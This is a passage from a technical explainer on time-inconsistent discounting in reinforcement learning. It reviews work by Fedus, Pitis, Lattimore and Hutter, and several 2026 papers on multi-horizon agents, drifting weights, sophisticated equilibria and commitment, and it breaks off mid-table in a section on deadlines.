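Unlike Rainbow, this version learned values for ten discount factors and acted on the weighted sum of those values. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fedus and colleagues trained another agent that learned all ten sets of values but acted only on those for the largest factor. It did nearly as well, and the difference was not significant. The gain therefore came from learning over several horizons rather than from choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting. Learning over several horizons probably helps the shared layers pick out useful features.

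The settings may also have kept any difference small. Fedus and colleagues list ten factors, a maximum of 0.99 and k = 0.01 for the agents that learned over several horizons. With these values, their spacing formula gives one factor of 0 and nine between 0.969 and 0.989. If the hyperbolic agent used the same settings, its discount curve was close to a single exponential after the first step.

Across 60 games, the agent that learned several horizons but acted on the largest factor beat Rainbow in 39, did worse in 18 and tied in 3. The differences were sometimes large. It scored about 65,000 in *Seaquest*, where Rainbow scored about 11,800, but about 900 in *Private Eye*, where Rainbow scored about 21,600. One cause of trouble was prioritised replay, which trains more often on past steps with large errors. Fedus and colleagues set the priorities by averaging the errors of all ten outputs, but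 preliminary runs suggested that using only the error for the largest factor worked better.

### When the outputs assume different policies

A weighted sum of values is itself a value only if all the outputs evaluate the same policy. Suppose the agent in the running example can take a reward of 1 now or wait one step for 1.3. If it trains each output by Q-learning, using that output's own best action, the outputs evaluate different policies.

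| Output | Take 1 now | Wait for 1.3 | Own best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Factor 0.9 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Average | 1 | 0.91 | 1.085 |

The average of the two best values is 1.085, but no policy has a value above 1 for the averaged agent, because the agent cannot both take the reward of 1 and wait for the reward of 1.3.

The error does not affect the choice in this state, because the agent compares 1 with 0.91 and takes the 1. It can affect earlier choices. One step before, the outputs for the coming choice are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.9 × 1.17 = 1.053, which average about 0.777. The agent would therefore turn down an immediate reward of 0.75, even though, from that earlier state, taking the 1 is worth only 0.7 and waiting for the 1.3 is worth 0.689.

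The remedy is to use the combined agent's next action for all the outputs. Both outputs are then based on the agent taking the 1. One step earlier they are 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.7, so the agent accepts the 0.75. If learning converges under this rule, the agent is sophisticated, because its values account for its own later choices.

Learning may not converge, however. Consider the job that gives a reward of −1 when the agent does it and 1.5 on the following step. If the outputs predict that the agent will do the job at the next step, waiting is worth 0.095 and doing it now is worth 0.05, so the agent waits. If they predict that the agent will never do the job, waiting is worth 0, so the agent does it now. When the situation looks the same at every step, neither prediction comes true, and the values may keep alternating between the two.

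The published agents differ on this point. In Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model, every µAgent learns from the whole agent's transitions without taking its own maximum, so all the tables hold values for the same behaviour. Two agents from 2026, described below, also use a single policy for all their outputs.

Fedus and colleagues do not state which next action each output uses in training. Their proof assumes one fixed policy, but they describe the training as standard Q-learning, which would give each output its own best action. Pathworld could not reveal any resulting error, because the agent has nothing left to decide after its first choice. The Atari agent that acted only on the largest factor did not use the weighted sum, so such an error could not affect its choices either.

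### A policy without a clock

Even with a common policy, an agent that uses the same weights at every step restarts its discount function each time. Schultheis and colleagues criticise Fedus and colleagues' method because its values and policy do not change over time, and conclude that it fails to model preference reversals. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) add in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that the objective of such a policy resets at every step, so the policy may not be optimal for any fixed objective.

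The second criticism is correct, as the running example shows. Suppose the agent will at some point face a choice between a reward of 1 immediately and 1.3 one step later, but does not know when. Waiting is better if the one-step factor exceeds 1/1.3, or about 0.769. Judged from the start, the factor is 0.7 at step 0, 0.757 at step 1 and 0.806 at step 2. The best plan is to take the 1 if the choice comes at step 0 or 1, and to wait if it comes later. A *stationary* policy, which depends on the state but not on the time, must make the same choice every time. With restarted weights, the agent always takes the 1.

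An agent has good reason to follow the time-dependent plan if the discounting represents an unknown hazard, because surviving many steps is evidence that its environment is safe. A stationary policy does not use this evidence. Schultheis and colleagues calculate that if the agent's belief about the hazard rate is a gamma distribution, a common choice, the expected rate falls from a/b at the start to a/(b+t) after the agent has survived for a time t. If the discount function is only a preference, survival provides no such reason, and it is less obvious that the agent should follow the discount weights it had at the start.

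The criticism about preference reversals should distinguish between two patterns. A stationary agent can reverse its preferences, as the running example's agent did earlier, as long as its state shows how far away the rewards are. A time-dependent agent that follows its original weights does not. Moghimi and colleagues use "reversal" for a different pattern, in which an agent follows one stable plan that takes 1 dollar over 1.10 one step later if the offer comes at step 0, but waits for the 1.10 if the offer comes at step 365.

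Moghimi and colleagues simulate an investor who starts with 100 and can either buy a goal that costs 100 halfway through a 30-period problem or save for one that costs 150 at the end and is worth twice as much. The investor bought the early goal in 44 percent of simulations with hyperbolic discounting (k = 0.05), compared with 28 percent with an exponential factor of 0.99. They conclude that exponential discounting fails to capture preference reversals. But the hyperbolic discounter gives the late goal 0.7 times the weight of the early one, while the exponential discounter gives it 0.86 times the weight. An exponential factor of about 0.976 would also give 0.7, so the result may reflect how much the investor discounts over those 15 periods rather than the shape of the discount curve.

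### Adding the time step

The repair is to let the values depend on the time since the start. For an agent at step t, the Bellman equation for the best plan becomes

Qₜ(s, a) = R(s, a) + [D(t+1)/D(t)] × maxₐ′ Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′),

with an average over the next states if chance plays a role. The one-step factor now belongs to a date, as in calendar discounting, so the agent has no reason to change its plan later. Schultheis and colleagues derived the continuous-time version in 2022. They train a network that takes both the state and the time as inputs, by sampling many pairs of states and times and reducing the amount by which the network violates the equation. Their method needs a model of how the environment works.

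Moghimi and colleagues apply the idea to an agent that learns from experience and has several outputs. They keep an output for each discount factor but change its weight over time. If output i has weight wᵢ at the start, its weight at step t is

wᵢγᵢ^t / Σⱼ wⱼγⱼ^t.

These are the shares pᵢ(t) from the variance formula. The agent becomes more patient as it ages, at exactly the rate its original discount function requires.

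The network receives the time step along with the game image. Each output predicts a distribution of possible returns so that the method can also represent attitudes to risk, though the Atari agents maximise the average. During training, the agent uses the weights for the next time step to find the next action with the highest weighted sum, and all the outputs learn from that action. Using ten outputs instead of one increased training time by less than 5 percent.

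Moghimi and colleagues trained this agent on 50 Atari games with k = 0.05 and a maximum factor of 0.999. They ran it three times per game for 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount, and left out some especially difficult games. They compared it with four others:

| Comparison agent | Sees the time step? | Games in which the consistent agent scored higher | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
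| Ten factors, fixed weights | No | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Ten factors, fixed weights | Yes | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Ten factors, acts on the largest | No | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| Single factor of 0.99 | No | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

### How much of the gain comes from consistency?

Some of the consistent agent's advantage comes from seeing the time step. When the agent with fixed weights also sees it, the consistent agent's median improvement falls from 18.1 to 8.0 percent. Moghimi and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to consistency, since both agents then have the same information. If the two were equally good, the consistent agent would win 33 or more of 50 games about 1.6 percent of the time, so the difference is probably real, but three runs per game are few for such noisy scores.

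The two agents also differ in patience. The consistent agent shifts its weight towards the larger discount factors during a game, while the other agent always acts with its starting weights. The game score adds up rewards without discounting them, so a more patient agent may score higher even if consistency doesn't help. A direct test of consistency would compare the agents on rewards discounted from the start of the game, which is what the consistent agent tries to maximise.

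The coarse approximation of the hyperbola makes this difference larger. With the published settings, the spacing formula gives the lowest output about a third of the total weight and a discount factor of 0, which means that output counts only the immediate reward. A reward one step away therefore has about 0.65 times the weight of an immediate one, while the hyperbola with k = 0.05 would give it 0.95.

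| Step in the game | Consistent agent's weight on a reward one step away | Fixed-weight agent's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.65 |

The consistent agent drops the discount factor of zero after the first step, while the fixed-weight agent keeps it for the whole game. The experiment so compares an increasingly patient agent with one whose present bias is much stronger than the intended hyperbola would produce. It is unclear how much this extra bias lowers the scores, because actions in these games often take many steps to earn a reward.

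In 36 games, the consistent agent beats an agent that acts only on its largest discount factor, even though this largest-factor agent is patient from the start. But the largest-factor agent does not observe the time step. Moghimi and colleagues did not test a version that does, which would help separate the effect of patience from that of the changing weights.

The 40 wins over the agent with a single discount factor of 0.99 are the weakest evidence for consistency, because that agent has one output instead of ten, does not receive the time step as input, and gives little weight to rewards several hundred steps away. An agent that learned ten horizons and acted on the largest also beat it in 30 games, with a median improvement of 9.6 percent. This supports Fedus and colleagues' conclusion that learning several horizons helps even when the agent does not combine them to choose its actions.

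### Learning the weights

A designer may not know which discount function suits a task. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which one option yields an immediate reward of 10, and the other yields 50 one step later and −50 the step after that. An agent chooses the second option if its discount factor is between about 0.28 and 0.72, and the first if the factor is lower or higher. Raising the factor can therefore switch the agent's choice to the second option and then back to the first. If an agent averages the values under factors of 0.5 and 0.9 equally, the second option is worth 8.5, so the agent chooses the first.

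Samiei and colleagues, who drew partly on recordings from dopamine neurons, let an agent learn how to weight its discount factors. The agent keeps a table of values for each of ten factors from 0.5 to 1, and a small network sets each table's weight based on the current state. Every table learns from the agent's overall policy, so the weighted sum does not mix values from different policies. The network adjusts the weights to reduce the temporal-difference error of the combined value, calculated without discounting.

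They tested the agent on three tasks in a simulated grid, one after the other, with 4,000 episodes of each:

- In the foraging task, the agent collects 40 scattered rewards. Planning horizons of 16 or 32 steps (factors of about 0.94 and 0.97) had worked best for agents with a single factor.
- In the goal task, it has to reach a reward of 40 while avoiding small penalties. Horizons from 32 to 512 steps had worked best.
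- In the four-room task, it has to reach a reward of 36 before it disappears and then collect eight smaller ones worth 4 in total. A horizon of 128 steps had worked best.

The agent earned between 36 and 40 points per episode in all ten runs, about as many as with the best single factors, without anyone choosing a factor for each task. In the four-room task, it collected the large reward in every run but collected the small ones less reliably. In five runs of that task, it put more weight on factors that had performed worse on their own. It also needed the designers to reset its exploration and learning rates at each change of task and to choose a learning rate for each task.

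The training target does not fully explain the weights. The foraging rewards are all positive, so a table with a factor below 1 gives lower values than an undiscounted one. If the tables were exact, the combined value would match the undiscounted target everywhere only if all the weight were on the factor 1. The agent instead favoured factors from 0.5 to 0.97. One possible reason is that values over long horizons are harder to learn, so the weights may depend on how reliable each table is as well as on how far ahead the agent needs to look.

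State-dependent weights can also make an agent inconsistent, because the weights may be different in the next state. Applying the current state's discount factor to every later step can cause inconsistency for the same reason. Samiei and colleagues measured total reward and the learned weights but did not test whether the agent kept to its plans.

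## How can such an agent be made consistent?

An agent with averaged discounting keeps to its plans if it shifts its weights towards the larger discount factor at a particular rate, instead of resetting them at every step. It can treat the shifting weights as preferences or as beliefs about a risk. However, its initial weights then govern all its later choices. An agent that keeps resetting its weights can still take its own future choices into account and so avoid making plans that it will later drop, but this can leave it with a poor outcome.

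### Letting the weights drift

Pitis's impossibility theorem applies to an agent that combines its objectives with the same weights however it reached its present state. Pitis then drops this restriction, so that weights of w₁ and w₂ before an action may become w₁′ and w₂′ after it. As before, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences in value between two follow-up plans under the two objectives. The agent ranks the plans the same way before and after the action if

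w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂ = γ(w₁′Δ₁ + w₂′Δ₂),

where γ is the discount factor of the agent as a whole. When the weights could not change, this equation forced γ₁ and γ₂ to be equal. Now it holds for every pair of plans if

w₁′ = w₁γ₁/γ and w₂′ = w₂γ₂/γ.

Pitis's possibility theorem shows that a combined ranking can meet all the conditions of the impossibility theorem if the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor at every step. These weights are unique up to a common scale factor.

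With constant factors, the weights after t steps are proportional to wᵢγᵢ^t. In the running example, the weight of the factor 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.64 after one step and to 0.95 after five. If the agent starts two steps before a choice between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1.3 one step later, it plans to wait for the larger reward. By the time it chooses, the factor 0.9 has 76 percent of the weight, so the agent values the later reward at 1.3 × 0.806, or about 1.05, and waits as planned. It also follows its plan for the job with the penalty of 1 and the reward of 1.5, doing it at the third step instead of postponing it forever.

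The rule also corrects the agent that kept playing and never worked. After one step, the agent weights play by 0.5 and work by 0.9. Playing again would gain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and lose 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works.

The drawback is that the largest discount factor eventually determines the agent's choices alone. Pitis mentions a household robot that serves a couple, Alice and Bob. If Alice's factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5, the robot gives Alice 95 percent of the weight after five steps. This fits Bob's preferences at the start, when he valued a reward five steps away at only 3 percent of its full worth. But when the fifth step arrives, he values an immediate reward at its full worth, just as he did at the start.

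### What the agent has to remember

An agent with drifting weights needs some memory of its past. Storing its full history would be impractical, because even an agent that chooses only between work and play has about a million possible histories after 20 steps. Pitis's agent instead stores one number per objective. It starts each number at 1, multiplies it by γᵢ/γ after every action, and treats the numbers as part of its state. The rewards are then Markovian again because they depend only on this larger state and the action.

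If the discount factors are constant, a step counter holds the same information, so a counter was enough for the time-aware Atari agent. It is not enough if the factors depend on the state. For example, a robot whose discount factor for play is 0.5 in one room and 0.9 in another has to track how many steps it has spent in each room.

Pitis leaves the overall factor γ open. It could be the highest of the objectives' factors, in which case the weight of the most patient objective stays constant and the others shrink. It could also be set to keep the sum of the weights at 1, which in the running example makes γ 0.7 at the first step and 0.757 at the second. For a given start, both choices lead to the same behaviour, because γ rescales all the weights together. The choice does affect comparisons of how well off the agent is in situations it would reach through different histories. Pitis regards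 the choice as a question about values and warns against picking whatever seems to work.

### The same weights as beliefs

The weights drift in the same way if they are probabilities. Suppose the agent's chance of surviving each step is either 0.5 or 0.9, and the agent starts by thinking both are equally likely. By Bayes's rule, the probability of each case after the agent survives t steps is its starting probability times the chance of surviving t steps in that case, divided by the sum of these products over both cases. These are Pitis's weights, scaled to sum to 1.

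The same discount curve therefore leads to consistent choices when its weights are beliefs that the agent updates, but not when they are tastes that reset at each step. Two steps before the choice between a reward of 1 and a later reward of 1.3, both agents plan to wait. When the choice arrives, the agent with beliefs has survived two steps and puts its chance of surviving another at 0.806, so it waits. The agent with tastes returns to equal weights, values the later reward at 0.91 and takes the 1. Resetting the weights would be a reasoning error if they were beliefs, because it ignores the evidence of having survived two steps, but no fact about the world makes the weights wrong if they are only tastes.

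Surviving to step 2 gives the agent no reason to change its original plan, because the plan for step 2 applied only if the agent was alive then. The result is much the same in Sozou's version, where the reward is at risk instead of the agent. If the agent can see that the reward is still there, it updates its belief in the same way. If it cannot see the reward, it learns nothing about the hazard, but the reward has been at risk since the start, so the agent should keep using the time since the start. Restarting the curve is a mistake in this case too.

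A restart is right only when the risk starts afresh, for example when a robot moves to a new site with an unknown hazard. An intermediate case is a hidden hazard that changes occasionally. If the survival chance stays the same at each step with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches to the other value, old evidence becomes outdated. The agent's confidence that it is in the safer case then rises from 50 percent and levels off at about 67 percent, so its effective discount factor stays below 0.9.

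Lattimore and Hutter describe another way to make an agent's discounting reflect risk, which they credit to earlier work by Shane Legg and Hutter. The designer includes the risk in the agent's model of its environment and has the agent add up rewards without discounting them. This still produces averaged discounting, because D(t) is the chance that the agent is still alive at step t. The method works if the total expected reward is finite, but the designer can no longer directly control how short-sighted the agent is.

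If a designer chose the discount factors 0.5 and 0.9 only because they made training more stable, the agent has no hazard to learn about, but letting the weights change over time would still make it consistent.

### Giving up time invariance

Economists studying group decisions have also arrived at drifting weights. Millner and Heal's *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (2018) develops their reply to Jackson and Yariv, that a group can stay consistent by giving up time invariance.

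Millner and Heal conclude that the members' observed choices provide no guidance on which property the group should keep, because an exponential discounter ranks plans the same way with sliding and with calendar weights, so its behaviour fits both properties. They nevertheless argue that time-invariant preferences are often a poor description of how groups decide, and often a poor ideal.

Choosing suitable weights on the members can make a planner consistent. Drugeon and Wigniolle (2017), in *On Time-Consistent Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a proposal by Alcala to change the weights at every date so that all later planners choose what the initial planner chose. If the members discount exponentially, multiplying each member's weight by that member's discount factor at every date achieves this.

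### When the first moment rules

The usual objection is that the agent's preferences at the first moment then determine its choices at all later ones. One answer is to count its preferences at later moments as well. Economists use the word *self* for an agent, or a member of a group, at one particular step. Drugeon and Wigniolle propose a planner that maximizes a weighted sum of the values of every member's present and future selves. They choose the weights so that the planner discounts everything by a single factor γ, which must be larger than any member's factor.

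A case with exponential members shows why. For a member with discount factor δ and a compromise factor γ, we can give the member's first self a weight of 1 and its self at step t a weight of (γ − δ)γ^(t−1). A reward at step 1 then gets a weight of δ from the first self and γ − δ from the next, which adds up to γ. A reward at step 2 gets δ² + (γ − δ)δ + (γ − δ)γ = γ², and in general a reward at step t gets γ^t. The weights on later selves are positive only if γ is larger than δ, so a compromise factor of 0.7 would put negative weights on the later selves of the member with factor 0.9.

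In the running example, a planner of this kind might use a discount factor of 0.95. It keeps to its plans, but it can override the present selves even when they agree. It would pass up a reward of 1 now for 1.1 one step later, which it values at 1.045. Both present selves would take the reward now, because the later one is worth only 0.55 under the factor 0.5 and 0.99 under 0.9.

Pitis doubts that giving weight to later selves solves the problem. If time never ends, the values are bounded, and every generation gets a positive share of a finite total weight, the shares must eventually become tiny. For example, if each generation has half the weight of the one before, the first ten hold 99.9 percent of the total, so the first few generations dominate the decision instead of the first one alone.

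An agent could also ignore time and maximise the value that an average step gets from a fixed policy. In the work-and-play example, it would then work forever, for a value of 3.00. But playing once before working forever would raise the first step's value to 3.20 without lowering the value of later steps, so this approach misses this gain. Pitis points to a known conflict between taking all such gains and treating every generation equally.

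### Commitment for a while

Pitis's solution relies on discounting, which gives the distant future very little weight at the first step. Judged from that step, playing once and then working for 30 steps is already better than working forever, whatever happens afterward. By the same calculation, 25 steps are enough.

In *N-step commitment*, the agent lets its weights drift for N steps and then resets them to their starting values. The agent is consistent within each block of N steps, and the first step of a block governs only that block. The drawback is that the agent plays again after every reset.

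*Historical discounting* replaces the sudden resets with gradual forgetting. After each action, the agent updates the number yᵢ that it stores for each objective by the rule

yᵢ ← η · yᵢγᵢ/γ + (1 − η) · wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight that the objective would have if the agent were starting now, and η is between 0 and 1. With η = 1 the weights drift fully, and with η = 0 they restart at every step. In between, the influence of each past step fades but never drops to zero all at once.

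Pitis tests the rule on a version of work and play in which preferences change. Over the first ten steps, the agent shifts from preferring constant play to preferring occasional play. Occasional play has a discount factor of 0.9 and gives a reward of 0.5 only after a long enough break.

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
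| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.9, the value at the first step is 97 percent of the best possible. The agent still acts on its new taste after 15 steps, which the fully consistent agent never does.

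The overall factor γ matters more here than it did before, because it changes the size of the old weights relative to the new ones the agent mixes in. If preferences do not change and γ is 0.9, the agent plays forever when η is below 0.6, plays for a while and then works forever when η is between 0.6 and 0.9, and plays only once when η is above 0.9. With η = 0.63, the agent ends up working if γ is 0.9 but plays forever if γ is 1. A designer who uses historical discounting therefore has to settle the question that Pitis leaves open.

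The compromise also keeps some weight on the impatient factor. If the running example's agent uses η = 0.9 and scales its drifted weights to sum to 1 before mixing, the weight on the factor 0.9 settles at about 89 percent. But the agent's later weights are not rescaled copies of its first ones, so by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem it will still drop a plan in some environments.

### An equilibrium among successive selves

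The agent might instead keep restarting its weights but take its future changes of mind into account. Lattimore and Hutter treat it as a series of players, one for each step. Each player chooses a single action and values the rewards with its own weights. A policy is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if, after any history, no player can gain by changing its own action while all the others follow the policy. An agent that follows such a policy is called sophisticated.

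In a small example, an agent can take a reward of 4 now, or take 1 now and continue. If it continues, its second self chooses between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3. The first self weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2, and the second self weights rewards at the last two steps by 3 and 1.

| Outcome | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|
| 4 now | 8 | not reached |
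| 1, then 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, then 1, then 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent continues, expecting 9, but ends up with 5. A sophisticated agent predicts that its second self would take the 3 immediately, so it takes the 4 now, for a value of 8. An agent gets the 9 only if it can commit to its original plan.

In a problem that ends, the agent can find an equilibrium by working backwards from the last step. Lattimore and Hutter prove that endless problems also have at least one equilibrium if the numbers of actions and observations are finite, rewards are bounded, and the value of the far future shrinks to zero. They set all rewards after some step to zero, find an equilibrium for that shorter problem, and repeat this with later and later cut-offs. Some subsequence of the resulting policies always converges, and its limit is an equilibrium of the endless problem.

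Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which no single list of discount weights would make an optimal agent choose as the sophisticated agent does in equilibrium.

### Many equilibria, and some poor ones

In an equilibrium, no self can gain by changing its own action alone, but the outcome can still be bad. In the work-and-play example, playing forever is an equilibrium because, if later selves will play regardless of what the present self does, the present self gains 0.2 by playing too. Every self then gets 1.00, so foresight alone does not help.

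Working forever is also an equilibrium if the agent can remember its past. Suppose the agent's policy is to work as long as it has always worked, and to play forever after a single lapse. A self that plays now gets 0.5 from this step and 0.5 from all later play, for a total of 1.00, compared with 3.00 from working. Every self does three times as well in the working equilibrium as in the playing one, but the definition of equilibrium is no basis for choosing the better one.

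Lattimore and Hutter find two equilibria for the agent that counts only rewards from the current step and the next and never collected its growing prize. In one, the selves at odd-numbered steps would collect, so the first self takes 1/2. In the other, the selves at even-numbered steps would collect, so the agent gets 2/3 at the second step. They suggest that the first self could pick the better equilibrium because it moves first. But they note that there is little research on choosing between equilibria, and see this as a reason to use consistent discounting in the first place.

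For the job that costs 1 and then pays 1.5, the running example's agent has twelve equilibria that use no randomness or memory of past actions. Doing the job now is worth 0.050. Expecting to do it later is worth more than that if the wait is at most 11 steps, and slightly less if the wait is 12. Each equilibrium therefore allows the job only at every twelfth step, for example at steps 3, 15, 27 and so on. The best of these schedules is worth 0.112 to the first self, and the worst is worth 0.050.

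The agent can follow these schedules only if its policy can depend on the time. Otherwise, the only equilibrium is random, and the agent does the job with probability 1/19 at each step, waiting 18 steps on average. The job is then worth 0.050 to every self that has yet to do it, no more than if it were done at once. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, note that a deterministic equilibrium may not exist even with finitely many states. This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, which allows policies to depend on the whole history and therefore on the time.

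Similar problems arise when the agent only decides when to stop, like an investor choosing when to exercise an option. In *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates*, Deng, Yu and Zhang (2023) study a planner who combines many discount rates and faces a payoff that fluctuates randomly in continuous time. Stopping immediately in every situation is always an equilibrium in their sense, because the planner gains nothing by waiting if it expects its next self to stop at once. They prove that repeatedly improving any starting policy leads to some equilibrium.

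For some payoffs, including that of a put option, Deng and colleagues also give conditions under which one equilibrium is at least as good as the others from every starting point. Their conditions cover ordinary averaged discounting. If the planner instead transforms each member's value before averaging, there may be no best equilibrium, because which one is best can depend on the starting point.

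### Computing an equilibrium

*Policy iteration* is a standard way to find the best policy for a consistent agent. It calculates the values of the current policy, switches to the best action in each state given those values, and repeats. Each round improves the policy or leaves it as good as before. This guarantee fails with inconsistent discounting, because a change that helps the present self may hurt the agent's other selves.

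Three papers from 2026 try to compute equilibria anyway. Two of them use *entropy regularization*, which adds a bonus for randomness equal to λ times the entropy of the agent's choice. The agent then picks better actions more often but doesn't always pick the best one. Its policy therefore changes smoothly as the values change, and it can settle on the random choices that some equilibria require.

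In *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove that policy iteration with this bonus converges to an equilibrium at an exponential rate. They work in continuous time with a fixed final date, and the agent's actions can affect the direction in which the state moves but not the size of its random fluctuations. The values may not improve from one round to the next, so they prove convergence by showing that successive rounds differ less and less.

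The final date probably matters. In a problem with a fixed number of separate steps, the last self's best action does not depend on any other self's action, so the first round gets it right. The second round then gets the second-to-last step right, and so on back to the start. This argument does not apply to an endless problem, because there is no last step to begin from.

Cao and Wang study infinite-horizon problems and find that policy iteration converges in some cases but not in others. They prove that equilibria exist with the bonus, even with infinitely many states and unbounded rewards, and then let λ shrink to zero to prove the same without the bonus. For averaged discounting, they prove that policy iteration converges exponentially if the largest discount factor is small enough compared with λ and further technical conditions hold. After enough rounds, no self can gain much by changing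 its action, even if the bonus is not counted. A smaller λ brings the result closer to a true equilibrium, but it also slows convergence and may prevent it.

Their example of failure uses equal weights on the factors 0.99 and 0.01, with λ = 0.01. In one state, the agent pays 2 at every step and can pay 4 more to leave for good. If it expects to leave at the next step, its future cost is only about 3. Staying now then costs about 5 in total and leaving costs 6, so it stays. If it expects to stay for a long time, its future cost is about 51, so it leaves. Policy iteration alternates between staying and leaving forever. With the bonus, the problem has one equilibrium, in which the future cost is about 4 and the agent leaves with probability just under one half. The algorithm moves away from this equilibrium even when it starts nearby.

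In the successful example, which has six states and equal weights on the factors 0.85 and 0.10, the error shrinks exponentially. The two examples also differ in their environments and in λ (2.5 and 0.01), so we cannot tell from them how far apart the factors can be before the method fails. With factors of 0.5 and 0.9, policy iteration without the bonus fails on the job problem. It alternates between doing the job at once and never doing it, and so misses the equilibrium at 1/19.

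Both of these algorithms need a complete model of the environment. Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, learn an equilibrium from experience, without randomising the final policy. They split the problem into two stages:

1. The algorithm holds fixed a set of functions that describe how each self values the behaviour of the later ones. What remains is an ordinary consistent problem, and the algorithm improves the policy by *policy gradient*, which means nudging its parameters in the direction that raises its value.
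2. The algorithm then recalculates those functions for the new policy and returns to the first stage.

Guo and colleagues prove that the second-stage calculation converges for a given policy, but this does not guarantee that alternating between the two stages will converge. In two financial problems, the learned policies came close to the known equilibria. These were favourable tests, because the designers gave the learner the exact mathematical form of the solution in one problem and built part of it into the neural networks in the other. Even so, the results varied noticeably more between runs with non-exponential discounting than with exponential discounting.

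### Would the agent bind itself?

The running example only partly supports the claim that an inconsistent agent that can rewrite itself will become consistent at the first opportunity. The claim seems to follow from a sophisticated agent's willingness to give something up to prevent its own changes of mind.

The gain can be small. Two steps before the choice between 1 and 1.3, the agent would give up at most 0.025 for a lock, which is the full amount it loses by changing its plan. On the job problem, if it expects to follow the random equilibrium, it would give up as much as 0.062 to be sure of doing the job in three steps. That is more than the 0.050 the job is worth to it without that guarantee.

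The agent must also predict its later choices correctly. Suppose it trains a separate output for each discount factor, each as if the agent will later take the action that is best under that factor. Without a lock, the output for 0.5 is based on receiving the reward of 1 and the output for 0.9 on receiving the reward of 1.3, for an average value of about 0.599. With a lock on waiting, the average is 0.555, so the agent refuses the lock even if it carries no penalty. If both outputs are trained on the action that the whole agent takes, the unlocked choice has its true value of 0.530, and the agent accepts the lock.

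A lock on the agent's choice must also hold after the agent's preferences change. When the choice arrives, the agent values the immediate reward of 1 at 1 and the later reward of 1.3 at only 0.91, so it would give up as much as 0.09 to break a lock that it gave up at most 0.025 to set. Self-modification therefore doesn't bind an agent that can undo its changes as easily as it makes them.

In the work-and-play example, whether the lock holds depends on whether the agent can break it for one step or only for good. Working forever is worth 3.00 at every step. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, so every later self would like to make a single exception. But if breaking the lock means playing forever, which is worth 1.00, no later self would break it. A rule without exceptions can therefore keep the agent working when a more flexible rule would not.

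If the agent rewrites itself, the best successor by its present standards is one that carries out its present plan in every situation. That successor has drifting weights, so the agent has no reason to adopt a single discount factor. Replacing both factors with 0.9, for example, would make it wait for 1.3 instead of taking an immediate 1, even though it now prefers the 1. The rewritten agent therefore keeps the present bias it had when it made the change, and an agent that rewrites itself five steps later commits to a different plan.

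Rewriting the weights is better than locking in an action because the agent can still respond to new information about the world, though not to a change in what it values. In Pitis's test with changing tastes, the fully consistent agent works forever and never acts on its later wish to play occasionally. An agent that expects such changes and wants its later preferences to count has a reason not to bind itself completely.

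An agent whose discount weights reflect its beliefs about a hazard would give up no reward for a lock that commits it to its plan, since it expects to carry out the plan anyway. If an agent foresees its own choices, its willingness to give up reward for a lock can therefore help to distinguish a taste for early rewards from a belief about risk.

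## Does the agent favour near-term payoffs as a deadline approaches?

Every agent that can see a deadline switches to quicker payoffs as the deadline approaches, because slow ones would arrive too late. An agent that averages several discount factors and resets their weights at every step switches earlier than it planned. If it keeps its starting weights, it grows more patient with time, which partly offsets the effect of the deadline. An observer who sees only when the agent stops investing, or when it does a job, can easily confuse these effects.

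### Running out of time

Suppose that at every step an agent can make a new investment, which costs 1 immediately and pays 0.3 at each remaining step. With n steps remaining, the investment is worth

0.3 × [D(1) + D(2) + … + D(n)] − 1.

An agent that does not discount needs four payments to recover the cost, so it stops investing when fewer than four steps remain. With a discount factor of 0.9, four payments are worth 0.93, which is less than the cost, and five are worth 1.11, so the agent invests only while at least five steps remain. With a factor of 0.5, even an endless series of payments is worth only 0.3, so the agent never invests.

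The 0.9 agent's change of behaviour is part of its plan, and it would have chosen the same stopping point at any earlier step. Lattimore and Hutter describe an extreme case, *fixed lifetime* discounting, in which the agent gives full weight to every reward before a certain date and none to later ones. This agent is time-consistent because the cut-off date stays the same as time passes.

A shrinking horizon can also make an agent take more risks, even without discounting. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated driver in a queue of cars who has to reach an exit before time runs out. At each step, staying in the queue gives a 50 percent chance of moving up one place, while overtaking gives an 80 percent chance but carries a 10 percent risk of a crash. If the driver is one place from the exit with two steps left, staying in the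 queue first and overtaking later if necessary succeeds 90 percent of the time, slightly better than the 88 percent for overtaking at once. With one step left, overtaking is clearly better, with an 80 percent chance of success compared with 50 percent for staying in the queue.

### Five investments that the agent planned to make

The agent in the running example, which weights the discount factors 0.5 and 0.9 equally, judges the same investment differently when it is far off than when the agent reaches it. The table shows the value of the payments per unit of cost.

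| Steps remaining at the time of investment | Judged from far ahead | Judged on arrival |
|---|---|---|
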